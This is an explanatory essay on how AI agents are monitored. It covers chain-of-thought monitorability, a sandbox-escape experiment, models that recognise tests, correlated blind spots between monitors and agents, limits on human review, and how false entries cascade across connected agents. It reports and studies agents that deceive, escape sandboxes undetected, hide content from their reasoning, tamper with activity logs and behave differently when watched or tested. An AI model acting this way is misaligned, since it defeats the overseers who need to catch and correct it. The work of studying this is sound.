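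Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring an opportunity that might not last. They recommended using it alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Training is one danger, because if a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic designed its new training classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it, and OpenAI has described the same aim for its monitoring.

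A model may also write out less of its reasoning simply because it no longer needs to. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, a monitor can read those steps. The institute measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

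These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and a model that can solve an equation without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan a deception that way. Still, the result suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of everything a model has worked out. At the utility, this might matter little for false inspection entries, since an agent never needed much reasoning to make one. It would matter more for a deception that requires planning, such as keeping the inspection log, the parts orders and the crew calendar consistent with each other for months.

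The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment tested how well models can do this when told to. The institute had no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use, and a model with this ability may never use it to deceive anyone.

New designs could make the change more abrupt. Redwood Research (2026) warns that models could become much harder to monitor if they reason at length without text or send each other internal data instead of messages. It wants companies to report regularly on how far their designs allow this, with outsiders verifying the information. A utility that buys an agent cannot check this itself, so it might unknowingly lower its catch rate by switching to a better model.

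### What if a monitor can see only actions?

In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

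The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, against a monitor that lacked the most useful evidence, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the released model would escape unnoticed. It is better evidence of a trend, because another recent model, whose developer the institute did not name, reached 32%.

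The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. But 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute sees no sign of the trends reversing on their own.

Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI says the same of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. But their reasoning was still readable when they did so, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. A monitor that reads chains of thought can therefore still catch some attempts to tamper with other records.

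Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. In the formula, safer models lower the share of actions that are deceptive, but models that are harder to monitor lower the catch rate. If the utility's new agent deceives people half as often but the utility misses 20% of its deceptions instead of 10%, the number of undetected deceptions stays about the same. But the utility would catch fewer than half as many deceptions as before, and might conclude that the new agent had solved the problem.

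### Models that recognise tests

Developers judge how often a model misbehaves partly by testing it, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of Mythos 5.2 for signs that recognising a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%.

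As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed or by how much. A model might become more honest because it expects someone to check, in which case the test underestimates how often it deceives people. Or it might play along with a scenario it regards as fictional, as models may have done in some security exercises, and the test could then overestimate deception. Knowing that 43% of transcripts were affected is therefore a reason to trust the results less, but it isn't enough to correct them.

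Suspicion of tests could be useful. If an agent suspects that any task might be a test, and behaves well whenever it does, it will also behave well outside tests. But GPT-5.2 could already distinguish most ordinary conversations from tests, so developers can't count on agents staying uncertain. The benefit would also disappear wherever an agent had good reason to think nobody was checking, such as at a pumping station that no crew had visited for two years.

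Agents can also act differently when they know they are being monitored. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. They may just have been more concise, and may not have behaved any worse. But shorter reasoning gives the monitor less to read, so a developer that tests its monitor on agents unaware of it may overestimate how much it will catch in practice.

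### Can AI monitors keep up with AI agents?

If the utility gives its agent ten times as much work, it can buy ten times as much AI monitoring, so the share of the agent's activity that is monitored need not fall. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one advanced AI system now typically reviews the actions and reasoning of another.

More computing power can let monitors read everything, but it doesn't ensure that they recognise deception. If no available model can detect 5% of the agent's deceptions, monitors built on those models will catch at most 95%, however many are used. The utility needed to catch about 98.9% to keep undetected deceptions constant while doing ten times as much work, so even unlimited monitoring could fall short.

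It therefore matters whether different models miss the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that a language model judging other models' answers tends to favour models whose mistakes resemble its own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. So a utility that replaced both its agent and its monitor with better models might get fewer mistakes overall, but its monitor might miss a larger share of them.

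Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models. Some agreement was easy to explain, such as when two models shared a base model. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. Buying the agent from one company and the monitor from another therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

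*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found similar results. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting couldn't identify which. Monitoring doesn't have to go by majority vote. If one monitor out of five flags an inspection entry, the utility can send someone to look at the pump. Several monitors can therefore catch more than a vote would, as long as they don't all miss exactly the same entries. Acting on a single flag also produces more false alarms. If each of five monitors wrongly flags 1% of innocent entries and their errors are unrelated, people will have to check nearly 5% of those entries.

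These studies all measured answers to questions or judgements of people's résumés, and none tested how well models detect deception. Monitors and agents might share fewer blind spots there, because an agent that writes a false entry often has records showing that the entry is false, and a monitor with the same records only has to compare them. The risk is greater when the agent has reasoned its way to a false conclusion. If it concludes that an inspection "effectively" took place because a crew drove past the station, a monitor built on the same model may accept the argument too.

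When OpenAI announced its coding monitor, which ran on one of the models it was supposed to watch, a commenter asked whether a scheming model would decline to report itself. A member of the monitoring team agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought using its most powerful models made sense on balance. Most of the misalignment OpenAI saw was an obsession with finishing the task or appearing to finish it. The company also used several different monitors, including older models, to check every record.

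That is a reasonable answer to the problems OpenAI was seeing. An agent that cuts corners to finish its own task has no obvious reason to protect another agent, so even an identical model may report it. Older models may also have different blind spots, and they provide some protection if a new model has a fault that they lack. But older models are weaker, and models from one company tend to make similar mistakes, so the checks from several OpenAI monitors are probably not fully independent.

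OpenAI could measure how many fewer attacks go undetected when it adds monitors by giving each monitor the same synthetic attacks and counting how often all of them miss the same one. GovAI's recommendations would reveal the monitors' combined result, but not how much the extra monitors contributed to it.

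## How much AI activity can people oversee?

However many monitors an organisation runs, a person still has to decide whether what they flag is deception. Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI activity that people can examine properly in a given time. Working hours, tiredness, boredom and lack of practice all limit it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

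Accuracy alone doesn't show how much review an agent needs. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy could end up with about a third more work to review.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

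Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, of which 100 are deceptive. A monitor checks every run and flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Because innocent runs are far more common, reviewers receive about 10,000 false alerts and only 90 true ones.

At ten minutes per alert, the review takes about 1,680 hours a month. If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the company needs ten or eleven reviewers. Each will check nearly a thousand alerts a month and find eight or nine deceptions, provided they recognise every one they see.

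Nearly all of this work comes from false alarms. Doubling the number of deceptive runs would add only 15 hours of work a month, but raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% would require more than 100 reviewers. At a rate of 0.01%, one reviewer would almost be enough.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A monitor with that false alarm rate would require about 42 reviewers in the example above. Anthropic avoids most of this review by having the agent look for a safer way to continue when an action is blocked. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

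### Why queues suddenly get long

Ten and a half reviewers would be enough only if alerts arrived evenly and reviewers always worked at the same pace. Suppose a smaller team can clear 10 alerts an hour on average. When 8 arrive each hour, the average alert waits 30 minutes. At 9.5 an hour it waits 2 hours, and at 9.9 it waits 10 hours. Going from 8 to 9.9 alerts an hour adds less than a quarter to the team's work but makes the wait 20 times as long.

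These figures come from the simplest standard queueing model, known as M/M/1. It assumes that alerts arrive independently at random times, that the time each one takes varies randomly around an average (following an exponential distribution), and that the team handles them one at a time in order. The average wait in hours, including the time spent on the alert itself, is then:

wait = 1 ÷ (alerts the team can clear per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

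The wait grows so quickly because a team can't save spare minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. When the team is nearly always busy, the backlog from one bad morning takes a very long time to clear. If 10 or more alerts arrive each hour, the team never catches up.

A team can shorten the wait for urgent alerts by taking them first, or for all alerts by borrowing staff. But if one fault makes every copy of an agent misbehave at once, the alerts will arrive in bunches and wait longer than the formula predicts. Either way, the wait adds to the detection lag, so an agent could continue for most of a day after a monitor has flagged it.

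The quickest way to shorten the queue is to look at each alert less carefully. If the team spends five minutes on each alert instead of six, it can clear 12 an hour instead of 10. With 9.9 alerts arriving each hour, the average wait drops from 10 hours to under 30 minutes. Managers would see the shorter wait, but nobody would know how many deceptions the team missed by spending a minute less on each alert.

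### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Gradient Institute researchers (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "oversight saturation" for the way human review weakens when agents act faster than people can check. Adding agents makes the problem worse. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, and repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. They may then stop paying attention altogether, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

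Saturation can be harder to spot than a long queue because the reviewers still appear to be keeping up. Reid and colleagues warn that it may exist long before a specific failure gets through. If the utility's engineers approve every pump schedule within a minute, nobody can tell from the approval log whether the schedules are good or the engineers have stopped reading them.

### Approving by reflex

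Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to carry out individual actions. This doesn't prove that they approved requests reflexively, since most requests were probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which shows they were willing to disagree with it.

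Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

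Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who get through 50 requests may also click faster to begin with.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. But the result is probably too lopsided for these problems to reverse. Even if ordinary users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

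Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests off. A company that counts human approval of every action as a safeguard may not actually have it.

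### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can affect skilled people who are trying to do well. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the error.

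In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each using coding agents. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

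In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but much of it was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand the evidence. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Extra time doesn't guarantee success, but this difference is another reason to worry about a team that shortens its queue by hurrying.

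As with the utility's false inspection entries, the defective work looked finished and passed the obvious checks, though the defects weren't deceptions. The 39% figure isn't a general catch rate for human reviewers, because the tasks were short and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so this result is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds more widely, people reviewing the alerts in the earlier example could lose their alertness between one deception and the next, since about 110 innocent runs separate them.

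For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and many relied on its plan as an accurate account of what it had done. At the utility, this would be like approving a plan to inspect twelve stations and later treating the plan as evidence that they had been inspected.

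The developers also found code harder to review when they hadn't written it, and they had to review it again each time the agent made a correction. Some reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews took place in mid-2025, mostly at the company where the researchers worked, so they are better evidence of which shortcuts people take than of how common each one is.

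### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening with AI agents and that overseeing them damages the abilities that oversight requires. A World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the ability to notice when a clause is missing.

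Programming skill seems to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents a lot may not make up for being out of practice at programming.

But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill by using agents. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into other kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own decline, and early studies such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. None of this evidence comes from tracking the same reviewers of AI agents over several years, which would be a much better test. A decline in skill is plausible, but its size and speed are unknown.

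Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They think authorising actions in the middle of an agent's long plan is different from evaluating documents found by a search engine, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

People can get better at catching defects when they get feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. A reviewer who misses a deception at work usually gets no such feedback. The engineers who approve a false inspection entry will find out only if somebody later visits the station.

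Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, tired reviewers may reward agents for confident reports that are easy to skim. Later reviewers would then find the reports even easier to approve. This is a hypothesis, but if it is correct, the effects of reviewers' inattention would persist in the agent's behavior after training.

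### Finding out whether review still works

Reviewers can be confident and wrong, so asking them whether they are coping isn't enough. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the earlier example, the company could add 100 invented deceptions to its 10,000 or so monthly alerts. This would add about 17 hours of work. If reviewers caught 70 of the 100, their true catch rate for deceptions of that kind would probably be between 60% and 80%.

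If reviewers recognised 70% of the deceptions the monitor flagged, the overall catch rate would be 63%, well below the monitor's own 90%. The planted cases would also give reviewers some practice, by roughly doubling the number of deceptions they see. But these cases, like the synthetic attacks used to test monitors, may be too easy to recognise. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

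Reid and colleagues would also limit how many alerts each reviewer handles. When alerts exceed that limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. Reid and colleagues would also reserve some decisions for people to make themselves, which keeps their skills in use. Both measures reduce the speed that made the agents attractive, so managers will be tempted to drop them when work is busiest.

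### The case for interrupting selectively

Approving every step may be a poor way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

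Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be better than approving each step without reading it. The high rejection rate for plans fits this view, since people seem to think harder about one large decision than about many small ones.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not list suspected deception among the common reasons.

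Selective interruption therefore probably works well when problems are visible. An engineer watching the pump schedule may quickly stop an agent that is about to shut down two stations at once. But even an experienced engineer has no reason to interrupt an agent when it makes a false inspection entry.

People may also oversee AI less closely on complex tasks, where oversight matters more. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Possible reasons are that approving each step is less practical when there are hundreds of them, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. The data covers only one company's models, Claude classified the actions, and some customers may review the work later where Anthropic can't see it.

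An agent can help people oversee it by asking when it is unsure. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as scarce and argues for clear criteria on when an agent must pause and ask. Such criteria save people from watching constantly, but they work best when the agent is honest about being unsure, because an agent that is misleading people may not ask the question that would expose it.

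### What sampling, ranking and summaries save

Reviewers can also spend less time by looking at fewer alerts or reading less about each one. The table applies some of these methods to the 10,090 monthly alerts in the earlier example. It assumes reviewers recognise every deception they come across.

| What reviewers read | Hours a month | Deceptive runs they come across | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
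| Every alert in full | 1,680 | 90 | The 10 deceptive runs that the monitor didn't flag |
| A random tenth of the alerts | 168 | 9 on average | Those 10, plus 81 that it did flag |
| The top-ranked tenth | 168 | 60, if the ranking puts two-thirds of the true alerts there | Those 10, plus 30 that the ranking placed too low |
| A two-minute summary of every alert | 336 | Up to 90 | Those 10, plus anything the summaries leave out |

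Random sampling is the fairest method because no activity can escape it by looking unimportant. It can also turn up problems that no monitor was designed to detect. But it is very inefficient for finding rare events. If the reviewers ignored the monitor and read a random 10,000 of the 10 million runs, they would come across a deceptive one about once every ten months.

Ranking actions by stakes can reduce review work much more. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have large effects. In Anthropic's data, only about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so reviewing only those would cut the work by more than 99%.

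Ranking actions by their stakes can miss dangerous ones, because an action's importance may depend on what happens later. For example, a false inspection entry for a pump is easy to correct and affects nothing on the day the agent makes it, so it would rank near the bottom. It becomes dangerous months later, when someone relies on the pump.

Any filter that removes false alarms before they reach people may also remove real ones. Anthropic's automated check has two stages, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flags. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 real cases, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

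### Do better summaries help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with short summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

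The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the three kinds of summary, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps can apparently reassure people even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

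In the third study, the researchers built a display around the checklist and compared it with the original display. They reported differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A value around 0.2 is small and one around 0.8 is large.

- When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65).
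- They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one (g = 0.18).
- When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85).

With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the evidence that false confidence rose is only slightly stronger. Still, an organisation that adopts such a display because reviewers like it and work faster might not catch any more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that describing and summarising an agent's steps can create an illusion of accountability.

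### When the summary comes from the agent being checked

The researchers wrote the summaries for the new display by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display marked it as met. Relying on the agent's account was realistic, since many systems would take their summaries from the same source.

In the first study, one participant was using an agent to order food. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, though the browser showed only two. Nothing suggests that the agent was being deceptive, but a deliberately false entry would have misled the participant in the same way. A summary by the agent can save nearly all the reading time, but the reviewer then has to rely on the agent's honesty, which the review is supposed to test.

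Anthropic gives its automated check the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the check became worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic treats the check as a complement to monitoring the chain of thought.

People can take the same precaution by comparing the summary with something the agent didn't write. At the utility, that could be the location record of the crew's van or a photograph of the new filter. A summary written by a different model helps somewhat but offers little protection if that model sees only the first agent's report. Reid and colleagues note that when several agents have passed a task between them, no single log may contain the full reasoning, so even a careful reviewer may struggle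 to find the right record.

Reviewers don't have to check every summary this way. In the earlier example, they could read all the two-minute summaries and then investigate 500 randomly chosen alerts, spending ten minutes on each. This would take about 420 hours a month, a quarter of the time needed to read every alert in full. On average, the 500 would include four or five of the 90 deceptive runs, and the chance of including none would be about 1%. If the summaries were regularly hiding deception, the reviewers would probably find out within the month, provided the original records were accurate and the reviewers recognised the deception in them.

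## How could one unnoticed deception spread to other systems?

Both people and other systems read an agent's records, and the other systems may act on a false entry long before a reviewer sees it. This could lead to a cascading failure, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it.

Adding systems creates more opportunities for such failures. The number of possible pairs among n systems is n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, so 10 systems can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950. Most of these pairs will never be linked, though. If each system exchanges information with only five others, ten times as many systems will have ten times as many links, not 110 times as many.

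### When one agent's report is another agent's input

At the water utility, the purchasing agent reads a false log entry that a crew has inspected a pump, and it cancels the order for spare parts. It then reports to the finance system that the station doesn't need parts. This report is false even though the purchasing agent is honest, and comparing it with the inspection log won't expose the error because the two agree.

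*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent knew the value of every cell on a map and its partner knew only what that agent reported. The rules rewarded both joint success and individual advantage. The informed agent often exaggerated the value of poor cells, so its partner chose those and left the good ones for the next round. The partner had nothing to check the reports against, so reading them more carefully would not have exposed the exaggeration.

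Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of sending each other free text. In their example, a booking agent receives a vague request for a flight, assumes the traveller is an executive, and books business class from the wrong airport. If the request had come as a form, the agent would have had to ask for the departure airport because that field was blank.

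Forms help prevent omissions and misunderstandings, but they don't catch a false inspection entry with every field filled in. Reid and colleagues also suggest checking the final result against the original task, which would help more here if the check included inspecting the pump. Later agents can't be relied on to make this check unprompted. In a study Reid and colleagues cite of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier errors.

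### Shared memory, credentials and code

Agents can also spread a falsehood without sending each other anything. The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real.

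According to Reid and colleagues, the agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't stop the false claim from spreading. The invention may have been an error rather than deception, but a deliberate falsehood could have spread in the same way. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a general pattern in which agents treat what others wrote as a starting point, repetition makes it look better supported, and agents store unverified claims for reuse.

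If all the utility's agents share one login, the engineers can't tell which agent made a false entry, so they don't know which other entries to distrust. An agent can also use another agent's access by asking it to act on its behalf, a failure that Reid and colleagues call a "confused deputy". For example, the reporting agent, which has no access to the pumps, might falsely tell the control agent that an engineer has approved a new speed.

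A deception can spread furthest through code, because thousands of organisations may install the same package. The agent that invented identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. If the agent had fooled the maintainer, anyone who installed the next version could have received the code without dealing with the agent.

### Many systems with the same fault

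On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software on Windows. The update made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many computers could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them one by one.

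The affected computers all received the fault from the same source, so it didn't have to spread from one to another. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates before release approved this one because both the program and the update were written for 21 inputs from Falcon, which supplied only 20. A check can therefore miss a fault when it is based on the same mistake as the thing it checks.

Copies of one AI model can share a fault, and models from different companies may share some too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. Jo cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that such figures depend on the baseline used for comparison, since any two models will tend to agree if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

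The CrowdStrike failure was easy to notice because it crashed 8.5 million computers. A fault that made the same computers file false inspection reports would leave them all running, so it could go unnoticed.

### When the alarm fails too

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with the failure of alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, shortly after 2:14 pm. The operators received no message about the failure, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

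Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and shut down. Other companies phoned to ask about problems on the network, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and were restarting them, but didn't tell the operators that the alarms were affected. The operators realised at about 3:42 that their system wasn't working properly. By 4:13, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

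The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated also found that the regional coordinator's main analysis tool had been out of action for most of the afternoon because a technician had fixed a problem and forgotten to switch the tool back to automatic. This was unrelated to the alarm failure, so it was bad luck that an independent check failed at the same time.

If an agent controls a utility's pumps and is also the only source of fault reports, a quiet dashboard could mean that the pumps are fine or that the agent isn't reporting their faults. The utility could check by occasionally triggering a harmless fault and seeing whether it appears on the dashboard. This would reveal a broken alarm, but perhaps not an agent that recognises tests.

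### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and often can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents even if everyone is careful, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

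Connecting agents tends to increase both. When a clerk handled the utility's purchasing, they might have waited a few days and phoned the station before cancelling an order. The delay was inefficient, but it gave someone a chance to mention that no crew had been there.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that have both properties but few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety record to constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's.

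Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to measure them. He also argued that few disasters fit the theory, since most have ordinary causes such as managers ignoring warnings. The 2003 blackout partly supports him, because FirstEnergy had failed to trim its trees. CrowdStrike's failure does too, because the tight coupling was a choice. The company had sent the update to everyone at once, and it later began releasing such updates in stages.

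The critics are probably right that organisations can prevent many cascades involving AI agents. But the organisations they admire depend on experienced people who notice when something looks odd and say so. The utility would have fewer such people after handing the work to agents.

### How far would an error spread?

A simple model borrowed from the study of epidemics makes the danger easier to see. Let R be the average number of other systems to which each affected system passes an error. The first system passes it to R others, those pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first system, is:

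1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Suppose three systems depend on each of the utility's agents, and each of those systems has a 30% chance of acting on a false report without checking it. R is then 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, and the total is 10 systems, compared with 2 when R is 0.5. If the utility connects a fourth system to each agent, R rises to 1.2, and the formula no longer gives a finite total.

| Systems that depend on each one | Chance that each acts unchecked | R | Expected number affected |
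|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | No fixed limit |

An R above 1 makes a large spread possible but not certain. With four dependants, there is a 24% chance that none of them accepts the first false report, and about a 60% chance that the error eventually dies out. Otherwise, it keeps spreading until it runs short of new systems. In a large network with random links, it would reach about 31% of all systems.

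This makes it hard to learn from experience. Most errors would still die out after the utility connected the fourth system, so the managers could easily conclude that the connection was safe. But if better checking cut the chance of acting on a false report from 30% to 20%, errors would spread less than before, even with the fourth system connected.

The model leaves out a lot:

- It treats all systems alike, whereas an error in a central system will usually spread further than one at the edge.
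- It assumes that each dependant decides independently. If all four run the same model, they may all reject the error or all accept it. R is still 1.2, but the error will either stop at once or spread very quickly.
- It ignores overlap. Two affected systems may pass the error to the same third one, which can fail only once.
- It has no clock, and it assumes that nobody discovers the error and stops it.
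- It counts affected systems without considering how much harm each one does.

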